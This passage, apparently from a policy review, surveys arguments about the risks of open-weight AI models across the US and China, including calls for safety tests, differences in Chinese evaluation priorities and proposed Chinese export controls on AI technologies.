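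Other writers are concerned about open weights regardless of who publishes them. Özcan and colleagues want every developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and they propose tiers of openness based on risk. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, is also concerned about models that anyone can modify, but wants the United States to build safer open models so that it doesn't leave the field to China. Sherman warns against labeling models good or bad by country and calls for tests of what each can do. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that Washington and Beijing share an interest in managing the biological risks of open models.

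Several Chinese researchers also treat the risk as common to developers in all countries. In their guidelines, Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend more caution with open weights whatever the developer's nationality, and Lu, Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University want countries to cooperate against misuse. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the same risk thresholds to Chinese and American models, and its results were similar to those of Western researchers, according to the newsletter Import AI.

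*AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, observed that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese developer that prepares mainly for domestic tests would have less reason to build a biology filter. That is a fair criticism of Chinese practice, but it doesn't make a downloaded Chinese model more dangerous than an American one with the same knowledge.

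CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. Export controls that China proposed in October would cover 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply to deploying overseas a model that contains restricted technology, but not to a foreign customer using one through an API. If Beijing adopts the controls, Chinese companies may have to choose between keeping a capable model on their own servers and removing the restricted abilities from the version they publish.
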